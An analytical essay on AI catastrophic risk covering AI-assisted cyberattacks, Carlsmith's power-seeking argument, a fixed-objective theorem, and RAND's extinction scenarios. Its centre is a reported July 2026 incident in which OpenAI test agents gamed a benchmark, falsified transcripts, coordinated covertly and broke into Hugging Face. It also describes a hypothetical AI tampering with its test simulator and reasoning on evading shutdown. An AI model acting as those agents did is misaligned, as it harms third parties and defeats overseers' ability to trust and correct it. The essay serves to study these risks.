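If AI cuts the attackers' time from four weeks to one and the number of open servers still halves every week, attackers find eight times as many open servers. If owners also speed up, so that the number halves every day, attackers find only an eighth as many as they did before AI. AI therefore doesn't inherently favour attack or defence.

Repairs were slower than either column shows. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) cites figures from Censys, an internet survey company. Nearly a week after the release, only about a quarter of the PHP services that revealed their version had a fixed one, and upgrades had fallen off sharply after two days. In mid-November, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) put the unrepaired share at more than half. These figures probably overstate the danger, because some suppliers repair old versions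 without changing the version number. But nearly three-quarters of PHP installations were so old that the developers no longer supported them.

More automated defence would help, but the NCSC's Dave Chismon warns that defenders can't simply copy the attackers. An attacker loses nothing if their agent crashes a hospital's computers, but if the hospital's own agent crashes them during a repair, the defenders have caused the outage they were trying to prevent. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-assisted attacks may grow faster than automated defence. Bengio makes a similar point about developers in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), arguing that models' ability to help hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

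Defenders also have advantages. They can search their code for flaws before they release it, and no attacker can use a flaw they have removed. The NCSC is already using AI to look for flaws in government software and found hundreds of possible ones in a pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

However, better searching would have done little against the ARTEX attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that these tools mostly exploit basic neglect, such as default passwords and careless settings, which owners could have fixed years ago. A small company with no security staff used to be fairly safe because attacking it took more skilled work than it was worth. Attacks that need little skilled work remove that protection, so the gap between well-run and neglected organisations will probably widen.

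### From stolen data to mass casualties

Nearly all the harm so far has been stolen data, lost money and interrupted services. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. A 2025 attack directly cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million.

If we measure catastrophe in money, an attack only moderately worse than these would qualify, possibly even without AI. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. That is ten times the financial threshold in California's Senate Bill 53.

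No known cyberattack has killed people on a mass scale. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Britain and the European Union blame Russia's security service for a failed attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025. Boston 25 News reports that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. Losing power in winter could have killed some of them. To kill thousands, a blackout would have to last for days or weeks and overwhelm generators, shelters and help from neighbouring regions.

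The weakest step in the argument is from many costly breaches to lasting physical harm on a catastrophic scale. Keeping a city without water is very different from stealing a customer database. It usually requires knowledge of particular equipment, and the damage has to last even though people can switch to manual control, bring in tankers or replace parts. The attacks of 2026 show that AI makes break-ins easier, but they provide little evidence on whether it helps attackers cause lasting physical damage.

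Motive is another obstacle. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, attributes three-quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states. These states have the most skill, but their victims could retaliate against their cities and power grids. Horne says Russia deliberately keeps its campaigns below the threshold of armed conflict. Criminal gangs generally want a ransom, which a ruined country couldn't pay. AI could weaken this protection by giving similar skill to people with less to lose, which is also Amodei's worry about biology.

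### What if everything fails at once?

Past attacks may be a poor guide because they hit one place at a time. Engineers could quickly restore Ukraine's electricity partly because the rest of the country still worked. The best reply to the sceptics is that shared software and cheap AI labour could let attackers hit many places at once, which would slow recovery.

Suppose ten regional power companies each have a 5% chance in a given year that attackers disable their control systems. If these chances are independent, the chance of all ten failing in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same program and one flaw in it lets attackers into every company, the chance could be as high as 5%. Human attackers might lack the staff to exploit ten openings on the same night, but AI agents could work on all of them in parallel. If all ten companies failed together, their repair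 crews could not borrow from unaffected neighbours.

Organisations do share suppliers to this extent. A breach at one Japanese company may have exposed staff records from 22 of the country's 47 prefectural police forces, according to The Straits Times' *Data breach threatens to expose 125,000 staff records across Japan’s police forces*. Even without an attack, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone operations. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. Its forecasts deserve some weight because it predicted in 2025 that AI tools would give more groups the ability to break into networks, and ARTEX has since done so.

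This reply makes simultaneous failure much more believable than the history of separate attacks suggests, but sharing systems also helps with repairs. OVHcloud's *php2shell* (2026) explains that the French hosting company repaired PHP centrally for more than 6 million websites, including those on eight old versions that had received no official fix. Most organisations recovered from the CrowdStrike failure within days. PHP's flaws were common to tens of millions of servers, but differences between those servers seem to have kept the number of break-ins small.

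The reply is strongest where attackers could destroy equipment instead of just stopping it. Technicians can restore a computer from a backup in hours, but a power company may wait more than a year for a new large transformer. If attackers destroyed enough transformers in several regions at once, fast software repairs would not bring the electricity back. Power companies could gauge this danger by counting their spare transformers and running drills to see how long they can supply a region with its control computers switched off.

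## The takeover scenario and the Hugging Face break-in

In the takeover scenario, unlike the pandemic and cyberattack scenarios, no person intends the harm. AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, acquire power because it helps with those aims, and become too strong for people to stop. For years the argument for this scenario rested almost entirely on reasoning about future systems. Then in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers without anyone asking them to, and outside investigators read what the agents had written during the break-in.

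### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the most careful breakdown of the argument. It considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make plans and carry them out; and that understand, reasonably accurately, what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The argument has six premises about the years up to 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

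| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that sometimes do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
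| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers subjective and highly unstable, and they are more useful for locating disagreements than for predicting anything. If we treat the first two premises as certain, perhaps because companies are already competing to build capable agents, the result rises only to about 10%. If we keep his other figures but cut the 40% for a complete loss of human power to 5%, the result falls to 0.6%. Someone can therefore accept his other five estimates and still think a takeover very unlikely, if they expect people to stop it.

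The argument also needs a reason why AI systems would seek power without being told to. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Swoboda and colleagues list self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and protecting one's goals from change. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none after someone switches it off. It would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off, even if it didn't hate anyone or fear death.

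Carlsmith thinks AI differs from other dangerous technologies because a capable system with the wrong aim might try to spread and to outwit the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does neither. A takeover in his sense need not kill everyone, since a permanent loss of human power is enough for his conclusion.

### A theorem about fixed objectives

Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports this premise with a mathematical proof. In the proof, a designer's real preferences are too complicated to write down, so the designer gives an AI a simplified objective, perhaps one learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. The AI works out how the world behaves and picks the plan that scores highest on this objective.

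One example is an AI that maintains software for an electricity grid and loses points for power cuts. Most cuts happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the AI relaxes the safety limits. To keep passing its tests, it alters the simulator that runs them. An incompetent AI would have done neither. The designer could forbid both tricks, but there are too many others to forbid in advance.

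The theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information needed (in bits) ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. p is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable AI could bring a given one about. If p is one in a million, the designer needs to list roughly a million safe outcomes to expect one of them to be achievable.

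The result holds under these conditions:

- The objective is fixed before the AI starts learning about the world.
- It rewards results only, regardless of how the AI gets them.
- The AI is capable enough to find and carry out the highest-scoring plan.
- Knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is, or about which outcomes are achievable.

The last condition is the least realistic, since someone who learns that people hate losing electricity can guess that they would also hate losing water. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes form groups of equal value. They argue that the information needed would still be enormous if similar outcomes are also about equally achievable.

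How large the objective must be depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, any given outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, and the AI should reach a safe outcome at least half the time. In the paper's simplest model, D is then about 2.3 bits and the objective needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is smaller than many film files. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more, because describing a single outcome could take terabytes and there could be millions or billions of outcomes to describe. This is an informal estimate and not part of the proof.

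They also point out that companies usually stop training a model before releasing it. A released model is no longer explicitly maximising anything, although it may behave as if it were. The theorem also doesn't cover a designer who keeps correcting the objective or who limits the AI's capabilities. They prove that with the right limit, even a crude objective can lead to better results than having no AI. The theorem is good evidence that a perfect optimiser with a fixed target would be dangerous, but we need experiments and incidents to learn how closely real AI systems resemble such an optimiser.

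### Four days in July

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

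The trouble started with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken using the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another, and within hours had worked out how to generate the right answer for any task. They did not submit these answers, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have received full marks on the second day.

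Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. Some coordinated the work and assigned jobs to others. By 10 July they had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of records showing how the scoring worked. On 11 July they got into its systems, and most of the agents then using the message board joined in. By the next morning they had reached private databases and code.

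To find out why, the investigators had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 in helping their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the classification in detail. Still, the agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored, and there was no sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face or gain power for its own sake.

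The attack is a fairly clear case of instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody gave the agents the goal of acquiring passwords, internet access or control of other computers, but all of these were useful for getting a good mark. The evidence on self-preservation is more surprising. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. One asked another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Most of the volunteers had little of their computing budget left or thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they gave up less than it appears. Still, their behaviour differs from the usual story of a selfish machine, and it is more worrying in one respect, because switching off a single agent achieves little if others carry on its work.

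The attack weakened before anyone deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them, but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

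### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than three people could read. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Sol made mistakes and tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive.

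OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published version. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, some readers objected to calling such an inquiry independent, since the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. The investigators admit they had this in mind when drafting, but they stand by their conclusions and say the published version notes any important removals. The basic facts are probably reliable, because OpenAI had little reason to let outsiders exaggerate an embarrassing incident.

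The larger problem is that the investigation's agreed scope left out the questions that matter most for the takeover argument: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Other readers blamed the test, because an agent given an impossible task and told to hack something is unusually likely to misbehave. That is a fair reason not to treat 700 out of 1,200 as a typical rate, but people often give AI impossible tasks without knowing it, so the objection is a weak reason to dismiss the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes by agents trying to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

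### Training and the taste for high scores

One explanation for the agents' behaviour is that training taught them to seek high scores. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The model may learn to do what the developer wanted, or something else that earns the same scores. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it.

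It is hard to tell from good behaviour alone which lesson a model has learned. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model trying to please its grader and a model trying to do the intended task act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended task. In the full study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive points in a single training run and trained them further on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. They then recorded whose wishes each version followed, and found that later versions sided with the grader more often.

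This supports the idea that the problem can grow with training, which a single incident cannot show. But the study covered only one run of one model, and OpenAI had given these versions no safety training. The study also does not establish that the same process produced the July attack. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it never meant to release. Outsiders know little about how OpenAI trained that model.

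Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback, described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how training could produce systems that seek influence. Such a system has a reason to score well in training, because good scores lead to its release. Training may therefore strengthen influence-seeking along with the behaviour the developer wanted. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano estimated a 22% chance that people build AI systems that take over. July's events and the o3 experiment show models paying close attention to how they are graded, but neither shows a model seeking influence for its own sake, so they do little to confirm or refute his estimate.

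The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who finds the worst case far-fetched, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The July agents' behaviour is some evidence against her view. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. Recognising this did affect how some agents behaved, including one that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

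### Gaps in the case for a takeover

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) contains the most thorough list of places where the takeover argument could fail. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but sees no good case that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

Several of Grace's doubts are about what it means for an AI to have a goal. A perfect maximiser would have a reason to control everything that affects its goal, but useful systems could be much less single-minded. An AI might manage a supermarket's prices well by following learned habits, without ever looking for a strange new way to increase profits. Grace expected companies to prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unexpected ways.

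The July agents behaved much more like the maximiser than like Grace's rule-following employee. For days they dropped methods that failed and invented new ones, in pursuit of a goal as trivial as a test score. Their behaviour considerably narrows this gap in the argument, at least for agents trained to be persistent. It does not close the gap, because Grace's point was about what companies would choose to sell, and OpenAI did not sell the prototype.

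She also questions whether intelligence brings power. A Stone Age genius would have struggled to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because people accumulate knowledge and cooperate. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people, and adding one brilliant physicist did not make the work quick. So we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any human to outdo a whole society.

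This is a strong objection to the idea of a lone machine seizing the world. But the July incident showed that AI agents can form something like a society too. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and invented a way to sign messages so that others could verify the sender. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Grace had guessed that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating. But Wijk and colleagues also describe false alarms, duplicated work and confident theories with no basis, so the 1,200 agents were far less formidable than 1,200 well-managed experts.

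Other gaps are as wide as they were in 2022:

- **Cost.** Grace would like some good romance, and notes that taking over the universe would help only if it were free. Most goals are easier to achieve by ordinary means. AI might find a takeover cheaper than she would, but the argument requires it to be the best available plan, and no one has shown that it would be.
- **Time.** Someone who wants to win the chess game in front of them should not spend years building up resources first. Short-term goals give little reason for a long campaign, and the July agents apparently wanted to pass a test that would end within days.
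- **Closeness of values.** An AI that learns human values from a great many examples may get them slightly wrong without disaster, just as AI-made pictures of faces are slightly wrong but rarely lack a nose. The agents' disregard for Hugging Face looks like more than a slight error. But one bad choice under pressure doesn't reveal what kind of future a system would bring about if it had control.

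Finally, Grace argues that the case proves too much. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do things no individual can, yet we don't expect them to end human control of the world. The natural reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or go to prison. Grace accepts that this may be the right answer, but says the argument then has to rely on it explicitly. That seems correct. The comparison also shows why a takeover, like a coup, becomes more plausible as organisations use AI to replace people who might refuse orders.

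### Would people notice and switch it off?

Many sceptics grant that a dangerous AI is possible and reply that people would have plenty of chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version, which is that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and would want to keep them alive for that reason. To do without people it would need a fully automated economy, which is a long way off and which people could decide against at many points. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (He has since become more worried, mainly about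 misuse.)

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and put little faith in the later ones. A system that outperforms people at almost everything would also be better at persuasion, trading and planning. It could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people and get what it needed from people who didn't know whom they were helping. A plan to shut the system down at that stage would depend on the system not having anticipated it.

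This reply works partly by definition, because a superintelligence that is better than people at everything relevant is also better at avoiding shutdown. The harder question is about the systems that come first, which are capable enough to do damage but make mistakes and need a company's computers. Checkpoints should work best on those systems, and the July incident tested several such checkpoints.

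Schmidt's first question was whether people would notice, and for several days they did not. They had also missed earlier chances to deal with the problem. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, so OpenAI paused several of its tests, investigated, fixed a weakness and erased the messages. It restarted the tests too soon, on 7 July, and within a day the new agents were communicating again.

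His second question, whether people would turn the computers off, has a more reassuring answer. The investigators found that after Hugging Face withdrew the agents' access, some agents noticed that their passwords had stopped working. Two decided to wait, and one told the others not to bother trying. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. There is no public evidence that the model did anything to prevent this. But according to OpenAI, the agents had gained administrator rights on part of OpenAI's own computing system by 19 July.

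The incident therefore weakens the assumption that people will notice in time, but it does little to weaken the claim that they can act once they do. The Checkpoints argument needs both. As Swoboda and colleagues state it, reaching a checkpoint gives people an opportunity to intervene, and the conclusion is only that they are able to prevent disaster. This can be true even if people keep missing their opportunities. Pinker's advice has a similar limitation, because it works only if every developer follows it, and a developer that expects to profit from a more capable system may not.

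### Earlier tests and speculative risks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no sensible organisation puts a new system in charge of something important straight away. The system first has to prove reliable in less important work, where one that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense would fail. They recognise that a system might behave well only while people are testing it, but treat this as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

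The July events offer evidence for both sides. The prototype misbehaved in a test, before OpenAI had given it any important responsibility, and OpenAI withdrew it. That is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the test itself led to a break-in at another company, so a failure during testing was not safe either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public, also took part. OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking for the exercise, and the investigators think those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. Even so, the model had passed enough tests to be released before anyone discovered that it would join such an attack.

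The agents also failed in a different way from the careless machine that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They had common sense about what people wanted, and they spent much of their effort on appearing to have passed honestly. Agents successfully falsified small sections of at least 7% of the transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about this concerned an automated scorer rather than human staff, which is somewhat reassuring. But if more training makes models more attentive to whoever is grading them, passing a test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a related precondition for the takeover argument, that some systems can distinguish training from real use. Such a system could pass every early test and still fail when the stakes are high.

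Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk". They use the term for a risk when we don't know whether its true probability is zero, but could find out through further research. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either on course to hit or not, and better measurements soon showed that it would miss. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because we know that it can happen and can't find out by measurement whether it will.

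By this definition, misalignment is no longer speculative, since agents have pursued aims their developer did not intend and damaged a third party in doing so. A takeover is still speculative, because we don't know whether any system people could realistically build would be able to hold power against them. This doesn't make a takeover improbable. If we have no way to measure the asteroid's path, calling an impact speculative gives us no reason to prefer an estimate of 0.1% to one of 10%.

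### From cheating on a test to holding power

Christiano's estimate and Carlsmith's argument both depend on a step for which there is almost no evidence. An AI that misbehaves to get a better score would have to become, or be replaced by, one that persistently seeks power and defeats the people trying to stop it. The table compares what this would require with what happened in July.

| What a takeover requires | What happened in July 2026 |
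|---|---|
| Many agents work together against people's wishes | About 1,200 communicated and about 700 joined the attack |
| The project outlasts the agents that began it | Agents handed notes to successors, and later arrivals copied earlier methods |
| The aim extends beyond the current task | Nearly all the activity concerned the test |
| People cannot withdraw the resources | The agents depended on other people's computers and lost access to Hugging Face |
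| The agents resist being stopped | The investigators reported no resistance, but did not study how the agents' runs ended |
| The agents control things people need, such as food, power or weapons | Nothing comparable |

The second row deserves more attention than it has had. Written notes could give a group of short-lived agents a longer memory than any of its members. The agent that started the message board passed its findings to a successor with a larger budget, and the project continued. This weakens the sceptics' fair point that an agent whose run ends in two days can't carry out a ten-year plan. The notes still have to reach new agents that share the aim, however. When OpenAI erased an earlier set on 6 July, new agents soon started again, but from nothing.

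It is much less clear whether they would share an aim worth a takeover. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward on its current task, and distinguishes it from AIs with related motives that carry different risks. An agent that cares only about its current reward has no obvious reason to want control of the world next year. People could also easily bargain with it by offering high rewards for good behaviour. An agent that wants high rewards for all its successors, or wants to ensure that no one can ever lower them, would have much more reason to seize the grading system and keep people away from it. The July agents did try to tamper with the scoring, but nobody has shown that they cared about any scores beyond those of the agents around them.

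Better abilities could make up for some of what was missing. A more capable group might have realised that no one was checking for cheating, submitted its answers and left no trace, or it might have hidden its copies where nobody thought to look. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If the next such group is better at hiding, there may be no more warnings. But defenders will also have better AI, and they will control the electricity, the buildings and most of the computers for as long as they choose to. Carlsmith's 40% for this step was a judgement about how that contest would turn out, and the events of 2026 did not measure it.

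Developers could test parts of the step fairly safely. They could run agents in a sealed copy of a company's network, tell them that scoring has finished, and see whether they stop. They could order a shutdown halfway through a task and record whether any agent tries to save its work, warn the others or delay. They could also plant a group of misbehaving agents without telling the security team, and time how long the team takes to find them all. In July, the equivalent time was at least several days, although the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people.

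## From catastrophe to extinction: the RAND study

A takeover need not cause extinction, but people who warn of "doom" often blur the difference. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some mean literal extinction, while others also count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Few describe how everyone would die. According to the Los Angeles Times, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI companies were not acting responsibly, wrote in September 2026 that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

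In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to describe scenarios in which AI causes human extinction. Vermeer explained their reasoning in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers assumed an AI that tries to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. Neither the collapse of society nor a war that killed billions counted as success. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

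This design usefully sets motives aside. Nobody can measure the motives of an AI that doesn't exist yet, but scientists know a fair amount about soot, viruses and greenhouse gases. However, the hypothesis is much easier to refute than to confirm. One convincing scenario would refute it, but finding problems with three scenarios can't prove it, because another scenario might be convincing.

### Nuclear war, disease and heat

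The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched every warhead, some people would probably survive, because people live in too many places to hit directly. Explosions over the areas with the most material to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

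Scientists disagree about how much soot from burning cities would cool the planet. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found uncertainties that accumulate at every stage from the explosions to the effects on society. It did not assess fallout, so it can't confirm the claim about farmland. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reports that scientists at American weapons laboratories tend to expect milder cooling than university scientists do.

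This dispute does little to weaken RAND's conclusion, because many people survive even in the grim estimates. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. That would be by far the worst event in history, but roughly 3 billion people would survive it.

Disease is a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000 survivors, the death rate would have to be about 99.99995%. These averages are slightly misleading, because if the 800,000 were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who could rebuild little alone. Recovery would depend far more on communities that avoided infection altogether.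 In 1918 American Samoa closed itself off and had no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to find and kill the people who had isolated themselves. The RAND team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

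The third route is to heat the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer does not expect ordinary climate change to kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this a "true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would help cause it.

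The heat scenario depends on nobody noticing the gas in time, and past experience suggests that people would notice. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was producing a banned gas, CFC-11, after monitoring stations detected about 13,000 extra tonnes a year. The heat scenario requires a few hundred megatons of gas, more than 10,000 times as much. But the scientists took several years to detect and report the CFC-11, and an AI that controlled the monitoring stations could falsify their readings.

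The routes could also combine. Nuclear strikes on surviving towns could make up for a less deadly disease, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Survivors of any one attack are therefore not proof that humanity would recover.

### What the AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues identified four requirements:

- The AI has the aim of causing extinction.
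- It controls the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help, and can conceal what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep going without people.

In their view, an AI that lacked any of these four would fail, and none of their scenarios could happen by accident. But they think somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

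The last requirement makes a quick attack self-defeating, because a pandemic that killed the people who run power stations and data centres would shut down the AI before it had killed the survivors on remote islands. An AI would therefore have to wait until robots could mine, build and repair everything it runs on. This is the weakest step in the argument from mass death to extinction, at least if the AI attacks while people still run the world. Engineers could learn more about this step by measuring how long a power station and a data centre can operate with nobody on site.

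### If the AI is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argues in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. The article argues that an AI could likewise take control after killing relatively few people, then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In the discussion below the article, a defender of this view allows the AI billions of years to do so.

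The Dutch case only partly supports the argument. Germany had already invaded with an army, its rule depended on Dutch officials and police, and other armies ended it after five years. The number of deaths before a surrender is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to win or keep control. But the occupation does show how deadly control can be, since the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

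If an AI already had secure control, most of RAND's obstacles would disappear. It would have the physical systems it needs and no one to hide from, and it could take a century to build robots. It would lack only the aim of killing everyone. But the Observatory reaches this result by assuming the hardest part, that the AI has gained control, and the Hugging Face break-in left open how that might happen. One reader objected that the argument "moves the goalpost", which seems right, because RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone, while the Observatory asks whether it could defeat everyone and then do as it liked.

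The new question matters more for existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of control, but it doesn't refute RAND's narrower conclusion. The Observatory makes a stronger point when it asks why a superintelligent AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. The same reader replied that any AI has a limited set of tools and that a critic should name another method. The lack of a fourth example is only slightly reassuring, since nobody in 1900 could have named nuclear weapons.

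### Extinction as a by-product

Other writers challenge RAND's first requirement, that the AI must want people dead. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would kill them while using the Earth's energy and materials for something else. The horse population collapsed once cars left people with no use for it, though nobody hated horses. An AI whose factories overheated the planet would follow RAND's third route without intending extinction, and it would not need to conceal anything if nobody could stop it.

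Paul Christiano replied in the discussion that an AI could spare humanity by giving up a tiny share of its resources. Leaving the Earth habitable might delay its expansion into space by about a month, which he thinks would lose it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Humanity already spends more than a trillionth of its own resources (about $100 a year) on many things it barely cares about. So an AI that cared about people even slightly might let them live. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as making it safe in general. Christiano is more worried about wars between AI systems, in which a delay of a few days could mean defeat.

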